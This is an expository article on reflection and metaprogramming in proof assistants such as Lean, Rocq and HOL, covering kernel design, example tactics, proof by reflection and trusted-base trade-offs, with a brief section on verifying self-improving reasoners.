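# Reflection and metaprogramming in proof assistants as tools for reasoning about reasoners

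## Proof assistants, and three things called reflection

A proof assistant is a program in which people or machines write formal proofs. It checks that every step follows from the rules of a stated logic. Engineers use proof assistants to show that a chip or compiler meets its specification, and mathematicians use them to check arguments too long or delicate for a referee. The best known are Lean, Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Agda, Isabelle and the HOL family, which includes HOL4. "HOL" stands for higher-order logic, in which "for all" can range over functions and properties as well as numbers.

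Some proof assistants can also treat their own formulas, proofs and checking procedures as objects, and prove theorems about them. Users can then ask whether the tool's methods are sound, and whether a faster method would be. This is usually called "reflection", which is an unfortunate name because the word has at least three technical meanings, and what is routine under one is impossible under another.

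### What a kernel checks

Users rarely write out a formal proof. They type a script of commands such as "use induction on n" or "simplify", and each command runs a tactic, a program that works out the small logical steps. Tactics are one kind of metaprogram, a program that takes formulas or proofs as input and produces formulas or proofs. They do a lot of searching and guessing, and users often write new ones, so they may have bugs. For this reason, one small part of the system, the kernel, decides whether to accept a proof. A buggy tactic may fail to find a proof, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem.

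*What is the kernel?*, by ammkrn, lists the parts of Lean's kernel: data structures for expressions and declarations, operations that work out an expression's type and decide whether two expressions compute to the same thing, rules for admitting new data types, and some optional shortcuts for numbers and text. It says that writing a replacement is "not an afternoon project", but that an amateur could do it. The kernel's size matters because a sceptic has to read its code. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) passes on a remark by J Moore, co-author of the prover NQTHM, that for years anyone who wanted to believe everything NQTHM had checked would have done better to read all the proofs than the code, because the code was longer.

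Kernels usually follow one of two designs, one of which arose from a memory shortage. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) reports that in 1972 Robin Milner's first proof checker, Stanford LCF, stored every proof as a data structure on a machine that could address little more than 1 MB. In the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept the theorems and threw away the proofs. Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early steps to make room for later ones.

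To stop users from declaring false theorems, Milner made `thm`, the type of theorems, an abstract data type in ML, a programming language that he and his assistants designed for this purpose. Only a fixed list of functions can create values of an abstract type, and for `thm` the list consists of the logic's axioms and rules of inference. For example, the function for modus ponens takes the theorems "p implies q" and "p" and returns the theorem "q". It raises an error on any other input. A user can write tactics of any complexity, but every theorem they return must be created by those few functions. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, counts eight primitive rules in HOL.

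The drawback is that nothing remains for an outsider to inspect. A sceptic has to trust both the kernel and the ML type checker that protects it. Harrison points out that this is easy to fix for those who care, since Wong altered HOL to log each primitive inference, and a separate program can then recheck the log.

Rocq, Lean and Agda follow the other design, in which the proof itself is an object that the system can keep and anyone can recheck. It rests on a correspondence between logic and programming that goes by the name "propositions as types". As Wadler (2015), in *Propositions as Types*, lays it out, each proposition corresponds to a type in a programming language, and each proof of the proposition corresponds to a program of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair: a proof of A together with a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof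 of B. Take the proposition "(B and A) implies (A and B)". Its proof is the function that receives a pair and swaps it:

`λz. (second z, first z)`

The input `z` has type B × A, so `second z` has type A, `first z` has type B, and the output has type A × B, as the proposition requires. Without the swap, the function would go from B × A to B × A, and the type checker would reject it as a proof of this proposition. Dependent types, which let the type of a result depend on the value of the input, extend the idea to "for all". A proof of "for every number x, x + 0 = x" is a function that takes a number and returns a proof of the equation for that number.

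In this design, the kernel is a type checker. Rocq's tactics build a program called a proof term, and the kernel checks that its type matches the theorem. Lean's manual describes the same arrangement. A small program, which sceptics could write themselves, is enough to check any proof. This property is called the de Bruijn criterion, after N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath system was an early example.

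Both designs rely on types, but in different ways that are easy to confuse. Paulson insists that LCF's abstract type has "absolutely nothing to do" with propositions as types, and he's right. In HOL4 every theorem has the same type, `thm`, whereas in Rocq and Lean each proposition is its own type.

A theorem can be false even though the kernel accepts it. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted theorem to be true: the kernel, the compiler, the hardware, the logic's own rules and the statement itself. An early version of HOL had an unsound rule for definitions, although the rule seemed harmless. It let users define a constant `c` by any equation `c = t`. If `t` is the statement "any two things of type α are equal", with α left open, then `t` is true when α has one element and false when α has two. The definition therefore makes `c` both true and false, and a user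 can prove anything from that contradiction. Gordon credits Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones with noticing the problem independently. It was fixed by adding a side condition on definitions.

Misleading theorem statements are harder to fix. Lean's manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and no checker can determine the meaning. The manual also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that the user write the statement in a trusted environment, build the submitted proof in a sandbox, and run the exported result through an independent checker as well as Lean's own.

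### One formula, three ways

Proving things about formulas requires formulas that a program can take apart. Consider x + 0 = x. On the page it is text, a row of five symbols. A parser turns the text into a tree:

`Eq (Plus (Var 0) Zero) (Var 0)`

The formula x + 0 = x is both a tree of symbols and a statement about numbers. The tree is data, like a list or a table, so a program can count its five nodes, look for variables or swap its two sides. The statement, which has no nodes, is the true claim that adding zero to any number gives that number back.

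Denotation is the function that leads from the tree to the statement. It needs an assignment `e` that gives each variable a number, and its definition fits in four lines:

```
value(e, Var i)     =  e(i)
value(e, Zero)      =  0
value(e, Plus s t)  =  value(e, s) + value(e, t)
holds(e, Eq s t)    =  the statement that value(e, s) = value(e, t)
```

Applied to the tree above, `holds` unfolds to e(0) + 0 = e(0), which is the original statement with e(0) in place of x. `Plus` on the left is only a label, while + on the right is addition. The language of the trees belongs to the inner logic, the one being described. The definitions of `value` and `holds`, and any theorems about them, belong to the outer logic. Here the inner logic contains only equations between sums, but it could be a large part of mathematics. Robert Boyer and Moore gave NQTHM a function of this sort, called `MEANING`. It is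 an ordinary recursive definition, and Harrison quotes their remark that "There is nothing magic or 'meta' about this function."

Quotation, also called reification, goes in the opposite direction, from formula to tree. It cannot be an ordinary function inside the logic, because functions give equal outputs for equal inputs. Since x + 0 and x are equal numbers, such a function would have to return the same tree for both, but `Plus (Var 0) Zero` and `Var 0` are different trees. A metaprogram, which works on the formula as written, therefore has to do the quoting from outside the logic. Nobody needs to trust the metaprogram, because the kernel can unfold `holds` on the proposed tree and confirm that the result is the original statement.

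Proofs can also be represented as trees. The outer logic can then define what counts as a proof in the inner logic and state that a given formula has one. The notation □φ means that φ is provable in a named system.

Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive consistent logic can define truth for the whole of its own language. So a denotation function can cover only fragments of the logic it is defined in, though these fragments can be useful.

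### Three uses of the word

**Proof by reflection** means proving a statement by running a procedure that someone has already proved correct. For example, a function `strip` might walk through an expression tree and delete every "+ 0". We prove once, by induction on trees, that `value(e, strip t) = value(e, t)` for every assignment `e` and every tree `t`. We can then prove an equation whose two sides differ only by a thousand stray zeros without taking a thousand rewriting steps. We quote both sides as trees, run `strip` on each and compare the results. If the trees match, the theorem about `strip` implies the equation. Harrison calls this computational reflection and stresses that its purpose is efficiency, since it shortens proofs without changing the strength of the logic. In 1995 Harrison also doubted that anyone needed it, since only one major prover had ever put it to practical use.

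**A reflection principle** is a statement of the form □φ → φ, meaning "if φ is provable, then φ." This sense of reflection concerns how much a system can prove. Solomon Feferman, who coined the term in 1962, meant axioms that express trust in an existing set of axioms. When φ is a contradiction, the principle amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of reasonable power can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, such a system proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ.

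The theorem about `strip` and the reflection principle □φ → φ both have the form "if this procedure approves, the result is true", but the first has an easy proof by induction and the second cannot be proved in general. They differ in how much the procedure covers. The theorem about `strip` concerns a small inner logic whose semantics the outer logic can define in full. In the reflection principle, the inner logic is the outer logic itself, and the procedure covers everything it can prove.

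**Procedural reflection** comes from programming languages and involves no proofs. Brian Cantwell Smith's 3-LISP, from the early 1980s, lets a running program inspect and alter the interpreter that runs it. That interpreter is itself a program that another interpreter can run, and so on without end. Asai's language Black, from the 1990s, belongs to the same tradition. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) gives an example from Black, where the rule for applying a function to its arguments is an ordinary variable. A program can overwrite that variable to make numbers act as multipliers, so that `(2 3 4)` evaluates to 24.

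Programs like this are very hard to reason about. Mitchell Wand showed in 1998 that, in one such setting, two program fragments are interchangeable only if they are identical except for the names of their bound variables. As the formula above shows, a surrounding program that can inspect the source text can distinguish x + 0 from x, so no simplification is safe. Amin's remedy is to allow a change to the interpreter only if it comes with a proof that it does no harm.

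### Reasoning about a reasoner that one cannot predict

Agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that works with mathematical models of reasoning agents, took an interest in these tools because of a problem about self-improvement. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, consider a system that rewrites itself, or builds another system, and must first decide whether the new version (the successor) is safe to run. If the successor is smarter, the current system can't work out what it would do in every situation, because a system able to do that would already be as smart. The current system has to argue from general properties of the successor's design. Soares and Fallenstein call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. This is a fourth use of the word, and it names a problem rather than a technique.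 Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched and concluded from this that it would be trying to win. In logical terms, Yudkowsky's rule is to mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers. One may say "every action that it takes is safe", but never "it will take this action, which is safe".

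The theorem about `strip` already has that shape, since it covers every tree and proving it doesn't require running `strip` on any of them. A proof assistant lets people try to prove such theorems about a whole reasoner, because a kernel is a reasoner small enough to describe completely, and the outer logic can express both the description and the argument about it. Real AI systems probably won't run on formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge this in the abstract of their 2015 paper on the subject, printed in *New report* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both worked. They still think proof is the best formal model of abstract reasoning available. The model soon runs into a problem. A system might try to argue that its own reasoning is sound, that its successor reasons similarly, and that the successor is therefore sound too. The first step is a reflection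 principle.

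## Writing programs that read formulas and build proofs

Most metaprograms don't need an argument that their reasoning is sound. They read the current goal as data, search for a proof by whatever method their author chose, and pass the result to the kernel to check.

Programmers used to need a second language, separate from the proof assistant's own, to write programs that read formulas and build proofs. The Lean community's online book on metaprogramming lists ML and Scala for Isabelle, OCaml for Rocq and Haskell for Agda. Lean 4's developers wrote most of the system in Lean itself, so a user can define a tactic in the same file as a theorem and use it on the next line. The MetaRocq plugin gives Rocq users something similar.

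### Lean 4: a goal is a hole in a term

Lean's parser turns the text of a file into a tree of type `Syntax`. Macros rewrite that tree until none of them applies. The elaborator then works out everything the user left implicit and produces a tree of type `Expr`, the form that the kernel reads. `Expr` has twelve constructors, and these seven do most of the work:

```
bvar      a variable bound inside the expression
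fvar      a variable or hypothesis from the context
mvar      a hole that something must still fill
const     anything defined earlier, such as Nat or And
app       one function applied to one argument
lam       a function
forallE   "for all", which also serves as "implies"
```

These trees are larger than the formulas they represent. The tree for x + 0 = x had five nodes in the toy language of `Plus` and `Zero`. In Lean it has 31, because `Eq` also takes the type of the things it compares, + takes three types and a record of how to add, and 0 takes a record of how to read it as a natural number.

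Metaprograms also need to look things up and keep track of what they have done. In Lean they run inside monads, which are types of program that can read and change background state and can fail. There are four main ones, each adding to the one before. A `CoreM` program can look up every definition made or imported so far. `MetaM` adds the holes and whatever fills them, `TermElabM` adds the elaborator's bookkeeping, and `TacticM` adds the list of current goals.

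Tactics share information through holes, also called metavariables. When a user states a theorem and begins a proof, Lean creates one hole whose type is the theorem. A tactic fills the hole with a term, and any new holes in that term become the remaining goals. The Lean community's book gives the example of proving f(f(a)) = a from a hypothesis `h` that f(x) = x for every x. Applying transitivity fills the original hole with `Eq.trans ?m2 ?m3`. The hole `?m2` needs a proof of f(f(a)) = ?b, and `?m3` needs a proof of ?b = a, where ?b is a middle value not yet chosen. Using `h` on `?m2` forces ?b to be f(a), which turns the other goal into f(a) = a even though no tactic has been applied to it. Using `h` again closes that goal. Lean then replaces every hole with its contents and passes `Eq.trans (h (f a)) (h a)` to the kernel.

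### A small tactic in Lean

The following tactic, adapted from pieces in the book, proves a conjunction by splitting it into parts and looking for each part among the hypotheses.

```
open Lean Meta Elab Tactic

partial def closeConj (goal : MVarId) : MetaM Unit :=
  goal.withContext do
    let target ← goal.getType
    match ← whnf target with
    | .app (.app (.const ``And _) p) q =>
      let hp ← mkFreshExprMVar p
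      let hq ← mkFreshExprMVar q
      goal.assign (mkAppN (.const ``And.intro []) #[p, q, hp, hq])
      closeConj hp.mvarId!
      closeConj hq.mvarId!
    | _ =>
      for h in ← getLCtx do
        if h.isImplementationDetail then continue
        if ← isDefEq h.type target then
          goal.assign h.toExpr
          return
      throwError "no hypothesis proves {target}"

elab "close_conj" : tactic =>
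  liftMetaTactic fun goal => do
    closeConj goal
    return []
```

The function is marked `partial`, so it needs no proof that it terminates. `withContext` makes the goal's hypotheses available, and `getType` fetches the statement to prove. `whnf` then evaluates that statement only far enough to expose its outermost symbol, so the tactic also works on a definition that unfolds to a conjunction.

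If the goal's outermost symbol is `And`, the tactic creates two holes, `hp` and `hq`, one for each half. It fills the original goal with `And.intro`, the rule that combines a proof of p and a proof of q, and then calls itself on both holes.

Otherwise it goes through the hypotheses in order. `isDefEq` tests whether a hypothesis and the target are the same up to computation, so a hypothesis 2 = 2 can close the goal 1 + 1 = 2. The first match fills the hole and ends the search. The `isImplementationDetail` test looks like fussiness, but Lean's internal list of hypotheses includes the theorem being proved, under its own name, to allow recursive proofs. Without the test, the tactic could try to prove a theorem by citing it. (Lean would reject the result, because the recursion never ends.)

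The last four lines let users type `close_conj` in a proof. `liftMetaTactic` passes in the current goal and takes back a list of the remaining goals, which is empty here. Given proofs `a`, `b` and `c` of A, B and C, the tactic proves (A ∧ B) ∧ C with the term `And.intro (And.intro a b) c`.

### The same tactic in MetaRocq

MetaRocq grew out of a plugin by Gregory Malecha that translated Rocq terms into a Rocq datatype and back. Anand, Boulier and colleagues extended the plugin to Rocq's whole logic in *Towards Certified Meta-Programming with Typed Template-Coq*. Their datatype, `term`, had sixteen constructors and closely followed the one in Rocq's OCaml code. The operator `$quote` turns a Rocq expression into a `term`, and `$unquote` does the reverse. For example, quoting the identity function on numbers gives a function node that holds the name "x", a reference to the type of numbers, and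 the body `tRel 0`. The 0 refers to the most recently bound variable, and the name is used only for printing.

An ordinary Rocq function has no side effects, so it cannot add a definition or look one up. Anand and colleagues got around this with the Template monad. A value of type `TemplateMonad A` is a description of a series of commands that ends in a value of type A, and an interpreter written in OCaml carries the commands out. In current syntax, a short program looks like this:

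```
MetaRocq Run (
  n <- tmDefinition "n" (2 + 3) ;;
  v <- tmEval all n ;;
  t <- tmQuote v ;;
  tmDefinition "n_syntax" t).
```

One example program defines `n` as 2 + 3, evaluates `n` to 5, quotes the 5 as a syntax tree, and stores the tree under the name `n_syntax`. Other commands turn a tree into a definition (`tmMkDefinition`), check that a tree has a stated type while unquoting it (`tmUnquoteTyped`), or pause until the user supplies a proof (`tmLemma`).

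The Rocq version of the tactic follows a pattern from the MPRI PRFA course notes *Meta-programming using MetaRocq*. This version runs at the start of a proof, when the hypotheses are still premises inside the formula.

```
Fixpoint search (n : nat) (ctx : list term) (goal : term) : option term :=
  match ctx with
  | [] => None
  | a :: rest => if lift0 (S n) a == goal then Some (tRel n)
                 else search (S n) rest goal
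  end.
```

Fixpoint prove (ctx : list term) (goal : term) : option term :=
  match goal with
  | tProd x a b =>
      match prove (a :: ctx) b with
      | Some p => Some (tLambda x a p)
      | None => None
      end
  | tApp f [p; q] =>
      if f == $quote and then
        match prove ctx p, prove ctx q with
        | Some hp, Some hq => Some (tApp ($quote (@conj)) [p; q; hp; hq])
        | _, _ => None
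        end
      else search 0 ctx goal
  | _ => search 0 ctx goal
  end.

Ltac close_conj :=
  lazymatch goal with
  | |- ?G =>
      run_template_program
        (mlet t <- tmQuote G ;;
         match prove [] t with
         | Some p => tmUnquoteTyped G p
         | None => tmFail "no hypothesis fits"
         end)
        (fun pf => exact pf)
  end.
```

`close_conj`, at the bottom, quotes the goal `G`, passes the tree to `prove`, and turns the result back into a proof of `G`. Inside `prove`, the `tProd` case handles "for all" and "implies". It adds the premise to the list `ctx`, proves the rest, and wraps the result in a function, since a proof of an implication is a function. The `tApp` case checks for `and`, proves both halves, and joins the proofs with `conj`, Rocq's counterpart of `And.intro`. Everything else goes to `search`, which returns `tRel n` if the nth most recent premise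 matches the goal.

`lift0 (S n)` is there because trees without variable names are awkward to compare. In the statement

`forall A B C : Prop, A -> B -> C -> (A /\ B) /\ C`

the three premises A, B and C all have the same tree, `tRel 2`. The number counts the binders between a variable's use and the place that binds it, and each arrow counts as a binder, so every premise happens to sit the same distance from its own variable. `lift0` renumbers a premise to fit the place where the search has arrived.

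The two versions are not equivalent. The `==` in the Rocq version is true only for identical trees, so a premise 2 = 2 would not close 1 + 1 = 2. But `prove` is an ordinary Rocq function that provably terminates, and people can prove theorems about it in Rocq (discussed in "Proving a proof-building program correct once"). Lean's `partial` hides the function's body from the logic, so people can't prove such theorems about the Lean version.

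### What the kernel catches

Suppose the Rocq tactic omitted `lift0 (S n)` and compared `a` with the goal directly. In the false statement `forall A B : Prop, A -> B`, the premise and the conclusion both have the tree `tRel 1`. The broken tactic treats them as equal and returns `fun A B a => a` as a proof that any proposition implies any other. That function has the type `forall A B : Prop, A -> A`, so `tmUnquoteTyped` rejects it. Without that check, the kernel would still reject it.

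The central property of metaprogramming in a proof assistant is that a bad proof cannot make an intact kernel accept a false theorem. A metaprogram can therefore use guesswork or unproved shortcuts, or call an external program.

Kernel checking leaves some gaps. A Lean tactic can fill any goal with `sorryAx`, an axiom that Lean provides as a placeholder for missing proofs. The Lean community's book uses it to "prove" 1 = 2, and the kernel accepts the result because the proof follows from the axiom. Lean prints a warning, and users can check which axioms a theorem depends on. MetaRocq also has a command that adds axioms.

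Deliberate sabotage is a bigger worry than mistakes. A Lean command can read and write files and change what existing commands such as `#check` do, including what they display. This helps explain why Lean's manual recommends a sandbox and an independent checker for proofs from untrusted sources.

A metaprogram written in good faith can still miss a proof or waste a lot of time. Suppose the goal is P(?x) ∧ Q(?x), where ?x is a hole, and the hypotheses are P(a), P(b) and Q(b). The Lean tactic matches P(a) first, which sets ?x to a, and then fails because nothing proves Q(a). It never tries b, which would satisfy both parts of the goal. A metaprogram can also loop, and the book warns that this may crash the Lean server. `isDefEq` uses heuristics to avoid unfolding definitions in full, and it can become very slow when they fail.

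Proofs can also grow much faster than the statements they prove. `And.intro` takes two propositions and their proofs as arguments, so a proof of a nested conjunction repeats the statement at every level. The full term for a thousand propositions joined as ((A₁ ∧ A₂) ∧ A₃) ∧ … contains about 500,000 references to those propositions, although Lean can store the repeated parts once in memory.

The property never lets us know in advance what a metaprogram will do. `closeConj` has the type `MVarId → MetaM Unit`, but so do a function that does nothing and one that always fails, so we learn almost nothing about its behavior from the fact that Lean accepts it. This is only a nuisance for someone proving theorems, who can run the tactic and see. But a reasoner that must decide whether to adopt a new inference procedure before running it doesn't have that option.

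### Catching errors before the tactic runs

One remedy is to put more information into the type. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, traces typed tactic languages from Delphin and Beluga through VeriML to Mtac and Mtac2. The last two run inside Rocq. As Kaiser, Ziliani and colleagues (2018), in *Mtac2*, explain, a metaprogram of type `M P` may run forever or raise an exception, but if it returns a value, that value is a proof of P. In an Mtac2 tactic like the one above, the case for conjunction could read:

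```
| [? P Q] P /\ Q =>
    p <- prove hyps P ;
    q <- prove hyps Q ;
    ret (conj p q)
```

An author who typed `conj q p` by mistake would get a type error before anyone used the tactic. The same mistake in the Lean version, writing `hq, hp` for `hp, hq`, compiles. The resulting tactic fails on A ∧ B but works on A ∧ A, so a test that used only A ∧ A would miss the mistake.

Kaiser and colleagues tried this on tactics from the Iris Proof Mode, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs that use memory. They list several mistakes that Ltac, Rocq's traditional tactic language, doesn't catch until the tactic runs. The person writing the tactic can apply a lemma that doesn't fit the goal, give it arguments of the wrong type, or supply the wrong number of follow-up tactics. Their typed version of one Iris tactic, `wp_pure`, rules out all of these mistakes when Rocq reads the definition.

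Typed tactics need extra annotation, since the programmer has to say how the type of each result depends on the formula under inspection. Even then, a program can have type `M P` without ever producing a proof of P. A program that only raises an exception has this type for every P, including false ones, and so does a program that loops. Some checks still happen while the tactic runs. For example, Mtac2 lets a program introduce a temporary variable of any type, even `False`, and a runtime check has to stop that variable from escaping as a "proof".

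The designers of Meta-F\*, the tactic language of the program verifier F\*, chose convenience instead. Its users cannot prove properties of their tactics. *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021) reports one team's experience with a tactic that generates specialised cryptographic code. After the team debugged it on their most complex example, the elliptic curve Curve25519, it never produced ill-typed code, even when other people used it. This is only one tactic, but it suggests why many users don't miss the types.

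A stricter approach, which researchers have used in Agda, is to define the datatype of formulas so that ill-typed trees don't exist. This would rule out the `lift0` bug, because `tRel 0` with type A could never stand where a proof of B belongs. But in a dependently typed language, types contain terms, and 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 count as the same type because they compute to the same thing. Some of these representations therefore treat terms that compute to the same value as equal, and every function on them must respect that equality. A function can't even count the nodes of a formula, since 1 + 1 and 2 have different numbers of nodes. Anand and colleagues judged the approach very hard to use for this reason. They kept raw trees and defined the typing rules separately, which lets programmers write a program first and prove things about it later. Agda's everyday metaprogramming also uses raw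 trees. According to Agda's manual, such programs run in a monad called `TC`, which gives them access to the type checker.

### The tools in 2026

Rocq users can write metaprograms with MetaRocq, as OCaml plugins, or in the languages Ltac2 and Elpi. Rocq's package index lists a MetaRocq release from December 2025. Users can also translate their MetaRocq metaprograms to OCaml to make them run faster, a feature listed in the announcement of version 1.0, when the project was still called MetaCoq.

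Bouverot-Dupuis and Forster (2025), in *Code Generation via Meta-programming in Dependently Typed Proof Assistants*, compared metaprogramming frameworks by writing the same program seven times across Rocq, Agda and Lean. The program reads the definition of a datatype, such as lists or trees, and writes the function that applies an operation to every element. Variable binding repeatedly caused trouble. In Lean they had to build recursive functions from low-level primitives, and their plugin had fewer features than the others. They found documentation lacking in every framework. They noted that verified metaprograms mainly interest the people who write them, since users can rely on the kernel to check the output.

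Language models now do a growing share of proof search in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) describes tools that let a model query Lean for the current goals and error messages while it works on a proof. In Yao's tests, GPT-5.4 produced programs with checked proofs for 95.0% of 423 specifications, using up to 50 model calls for each. The model does the job of a tactic here, and although it is far harder to analyse than twenty lines of Lean, the kernel checks its proofs in the same way.

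## Replacing proof steps with a verified computation

Every tactic so far has given the kernel a complete proof, and a complete proof can be very long. Proof by reflection, which the `strip` function illustrated earlier, avoids writing it out. The recipe has four steps:

1. Quote the goal as a tree.
2. Write a function that reads the tree and answers true or false.
3. Prove once that if the function answers true, the statement the tree denotes holds.
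4. For each new goal, let the kernel evaluate the function, and apply the theorem to the result.

The theorem in step 3 only has to show that the statement holds whenever the function returns true, not the converse. A function that always returns false satisfies the theorem trivially, and is useless but can't justify a false statement.

### Showing that 256 is even

In Rocq, one way to define evenness is by two rules. Zero is even, and if n is even then so is n + 2:

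```
Inductive even : nat -> Prop :=
| even_0  : even 0
| even_SS : forall n, even n -> even (S (S n)).
```

`S` adds one to a number. A direct proof that 256 is even applies `even_SS` 128 times and finishes with `even_0`. Each application includes its value of n, so the proof begins `even_SS 254 (even_SS 252 (even_SS 250 ...`. Rocq's basic numbers are unary, so 254 is 254 nested copies of `S`. Written out in full, the values of n contain 16,256 copies of `S`, and doubling the number being proved even roughly quadruples the size of the proof.

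The alternative is to write a test and prove it correct:

```
Fixpoint evenb (n : nat) : bool :=
  match n with
  | 0 => true
  | 1 => false
  | S (S m) => evenb m
  end.
```

Theorem evenb_sound : forall n, evenb n = true -> even n.
```

The theorem has a short proof by induction. (Since `evenb` goes down by two at a time, the induction has to cover n and n + 1 together.) After that, the whole proof that 256 is even is

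`evenb_sound 256 eq_refl`

Here `eq_refl` is the standard proof that a term equals itself. It counts as a proof of `evenb 256 = true` because the kernel treats two terms as interchangeable if they compute to the same value, and `evenb 256` computes to `true`. The kernel checks this by running `evenb`, which calls itself 128 times. The 128 proof steps have become steps of evaluation, which nobody has to write down or store. For 255 the function returns `false`, so the kernel rejects the proof.

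This example skips the quoting step, because 256 is already data that `evenb` can take apart. Most goals aren't like that.

### Equations in a monoid or a ring

A commutative monoid is a set with a zero and an addition that is associative and commutative. The equation (a + b) + (0 + c) = c + (b + a) holds in every commutative monoid. A step-by-step proof rewrites the equation by applying one law at a time until the two sides match.

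To replace the shuffling with a computation, we first quote both sides. Numbering a, b and c as variables 0, 1 and 2 gives these trees:

```
Plus (Plus (Var 0) (Var 1)) (Plus Zero (Var 2))
Plus (Var 2) (Plus (Var 1) (Var 0))
```

The normaliser lists the variables in a tree and sorts them:

```
flatten (Var i)     =  [i]
flatten Zero        =  []
flatten (Plus s t)  =  flatten s ++ flatten t
norm t              =  sort (flatten t)
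```

The sign `++` joins two lists. Both trees above normalise to [0, 1, 2]. The soundness theorem is:

`if norm s = norm t, then value(e, s) = value(e, t) for every e`

The proof uses sum(e, l), the total of the variables in a list l. Induction on trees shows that sum(e, flatten t) equals value(e, t), using associativity and the law for zero. Sorting a list doesn't change its total, because addition is commutative. The proof applies each law in full generality, so proofs of individual equations don't need to apply the laws again.

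A ring also has subtraction and multiplication, so the normal form becomes a polynomial. With one variable, a list of coefficients is enough, starting from the constant term. Both (x + 1)·(x + 1) and x·x + 2·x + 1 normalise to [1, 2, 1]. Harrison gives a two-line definition that turns such a list back into a value:

```
poly([], x)      =  0
poly(h :: t, x)  =  h + x · poly(t, x)
```

Soundness now means that poly(norm t, x) equals the value of the tree t at x, for every t and x. For several variables, the coefficients can be polynomials in the remaining variables.

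If the programmer forgets to delete zeros from the end of the list, x − x normalises to [0, 0] while 0 normalises to [0], and the tactic fails to prove that x − x = 0. The soundness theorem is still true, so the tactic never proves anything false. Rocq's `ring` tactic uses reflection in this way. The `ring` tactic in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, builds an ordinary proof instead.

### Choosing an evaluator

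How much reflection saves depends on how fast the function runs, and the fastest ways of running it require the most trust.

Higher-order logic has no rule for computation. *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle* (Abrahamsson and Myreen, 2023) describes how HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle sum the list [5; 9; 1] without one. At each step, a rewriting program looks for a part of the expression to simplify, compares it with every available equation, fills in the matching equation's variables, and rebuilds the expression around the result. The numbers are strings of binary digits, so even 9 + 1 takes several rewrites, each of which breaks down into primitive inferences.

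Rocq and Lean have an evaluator in the kernel, and Lean's `decide` tactic relies on it. Using this evaluator adds nothing to the trusted base, but it is slow. Rocq has two faster options. The `vm_compute` command runs the function on an extended version of the bytecode machine behind OCaml's interactive mode, and `native_compute` translates the function to OCaml and compiles it. Both enlarge the trusted base. The abstract machine behind `vm_compute` has a formal account, but Abrahamsson and Myreen point out that Rocq's implementation of it is completely unverified.

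Candle is a version of HOL Light whose kernel has a machine-checked soundness proof (see "Formalising higher-order logic inside itself"). Other HOL kernels stay small because their small size is the reason to trust them. Candle's developers could add a large new function to the kernel, provided they extended the proof to cover it.

The compute function translates the input into a compact form made of pairs and numbers, runs an interpreter on it, and translates the answer back. It then returns the theorem that the input equals the answer. Additions use the programming language's own integers, so 5 + (9 + (1 + 0)) takes three machine-level additions. Users supply the definitions of their own functions as theorems, so the kernel has already checked them.

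Abrahamsson and Myreen proved that every equation the function returns can be derived from the ordinary rules of higher-order logic. Candle never builds the derivation. Like Milner's Edinburgh LCF, it doesn't store proofs, so proving that a derivation exists is enough.

They timed it against the evaluators inside the other three systems:

| Task | Candle | HOL4 | HOL Light | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
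| Factorial of 1,024 | under 1 ms | 127 s | 17.6 s | 2,451 s |
| Primes up to 2,048 | 9 ms | 24.2 s | 83.4 s | 132 s |
| Reversing a list of 2,048 numbers 1,000 times | 0.1 s | 9.5 s | 4,203 s | 791 s |
| 1,000 steps of Conway's Game of Life | 8.0 s | 568 s | 14,623 s | 1,466 s |

The comparison leaves out Rocq and Lean, and it is a little unfair to Isabelle, which can also compile definitions to ML and run them, although that relies on an unverified code generator and compiler. Candle's function is limited to functions that take and return pairs and numbers, which rules out functions that take other functions as input. It also rechecks its assumptions about basic arithmetic on every call, even for 1 + 2.

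Lean's `native_decide` gives up verification for speed. It compiles the decision function to machine code and runs it. If the result is true, Lean accepts the statement using an axiom that compiled code computes the same result as the function's definition in the logic. The trusted base therefore includes Lean's compiler and any code that programmers have attached to definitions by hand, because Lean lets them replace the compiled form of a function with a faster one without proving that the two agree. Someone who attaches code that always returns true to a test that should return false can use `native_decide` to prove a false statement. The extra axiom appears when a user has Lean list what a theorem depends on, which makes audits possible (see "Judging whether a self-verification claim holds").

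*From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a Lean analysis of a competitive trading card game, illustrates the trade-off. Of its 2,627 theorems, 145 use `native_decide`, including all that verify a Nash equilibrium. Plain `decide` either failed or timed out, because the matrix calculations use a loop called `Fin.foldl` that the kernel can't evaluate efficiently. Rewriting the checks as simple recursion over lists would probably fix this, but it would take a lot of work and make the kernel run for far longer. Without that rewrite, one bug in how Lean compiles rational arithmetic inside the loop could invalidate all 145 theorems.

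This problem has existed since the technique was first used. Harrison describes how Boyer and Moore let NQTHM's users add their own simplifiers in 1981. Once NQTHM had proved that a simplifier preserved `MEANING`, it installed compiled INTERLISP code for it. But INTERLISP integers, unlike those in the logic, silently wrapped around when they got too big, so Boyer and Moore had to write a special addition function that failed on overflow.

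### Harrison's critique

Harrison wrote the 1995 survey largely to ask whether reflection was worth the trouble. Many researchers at the time considered LCF-style provers hopelessly inefficient because every procedure must reduce to primitive inferences. Harrison looked for theory or case studies to support this view and found none. A year earlier, Rob Arthan had asked for a natural problem that has a practical decision procedure but no practical way of finding a proof from primitive steps, and nobody had produced one.

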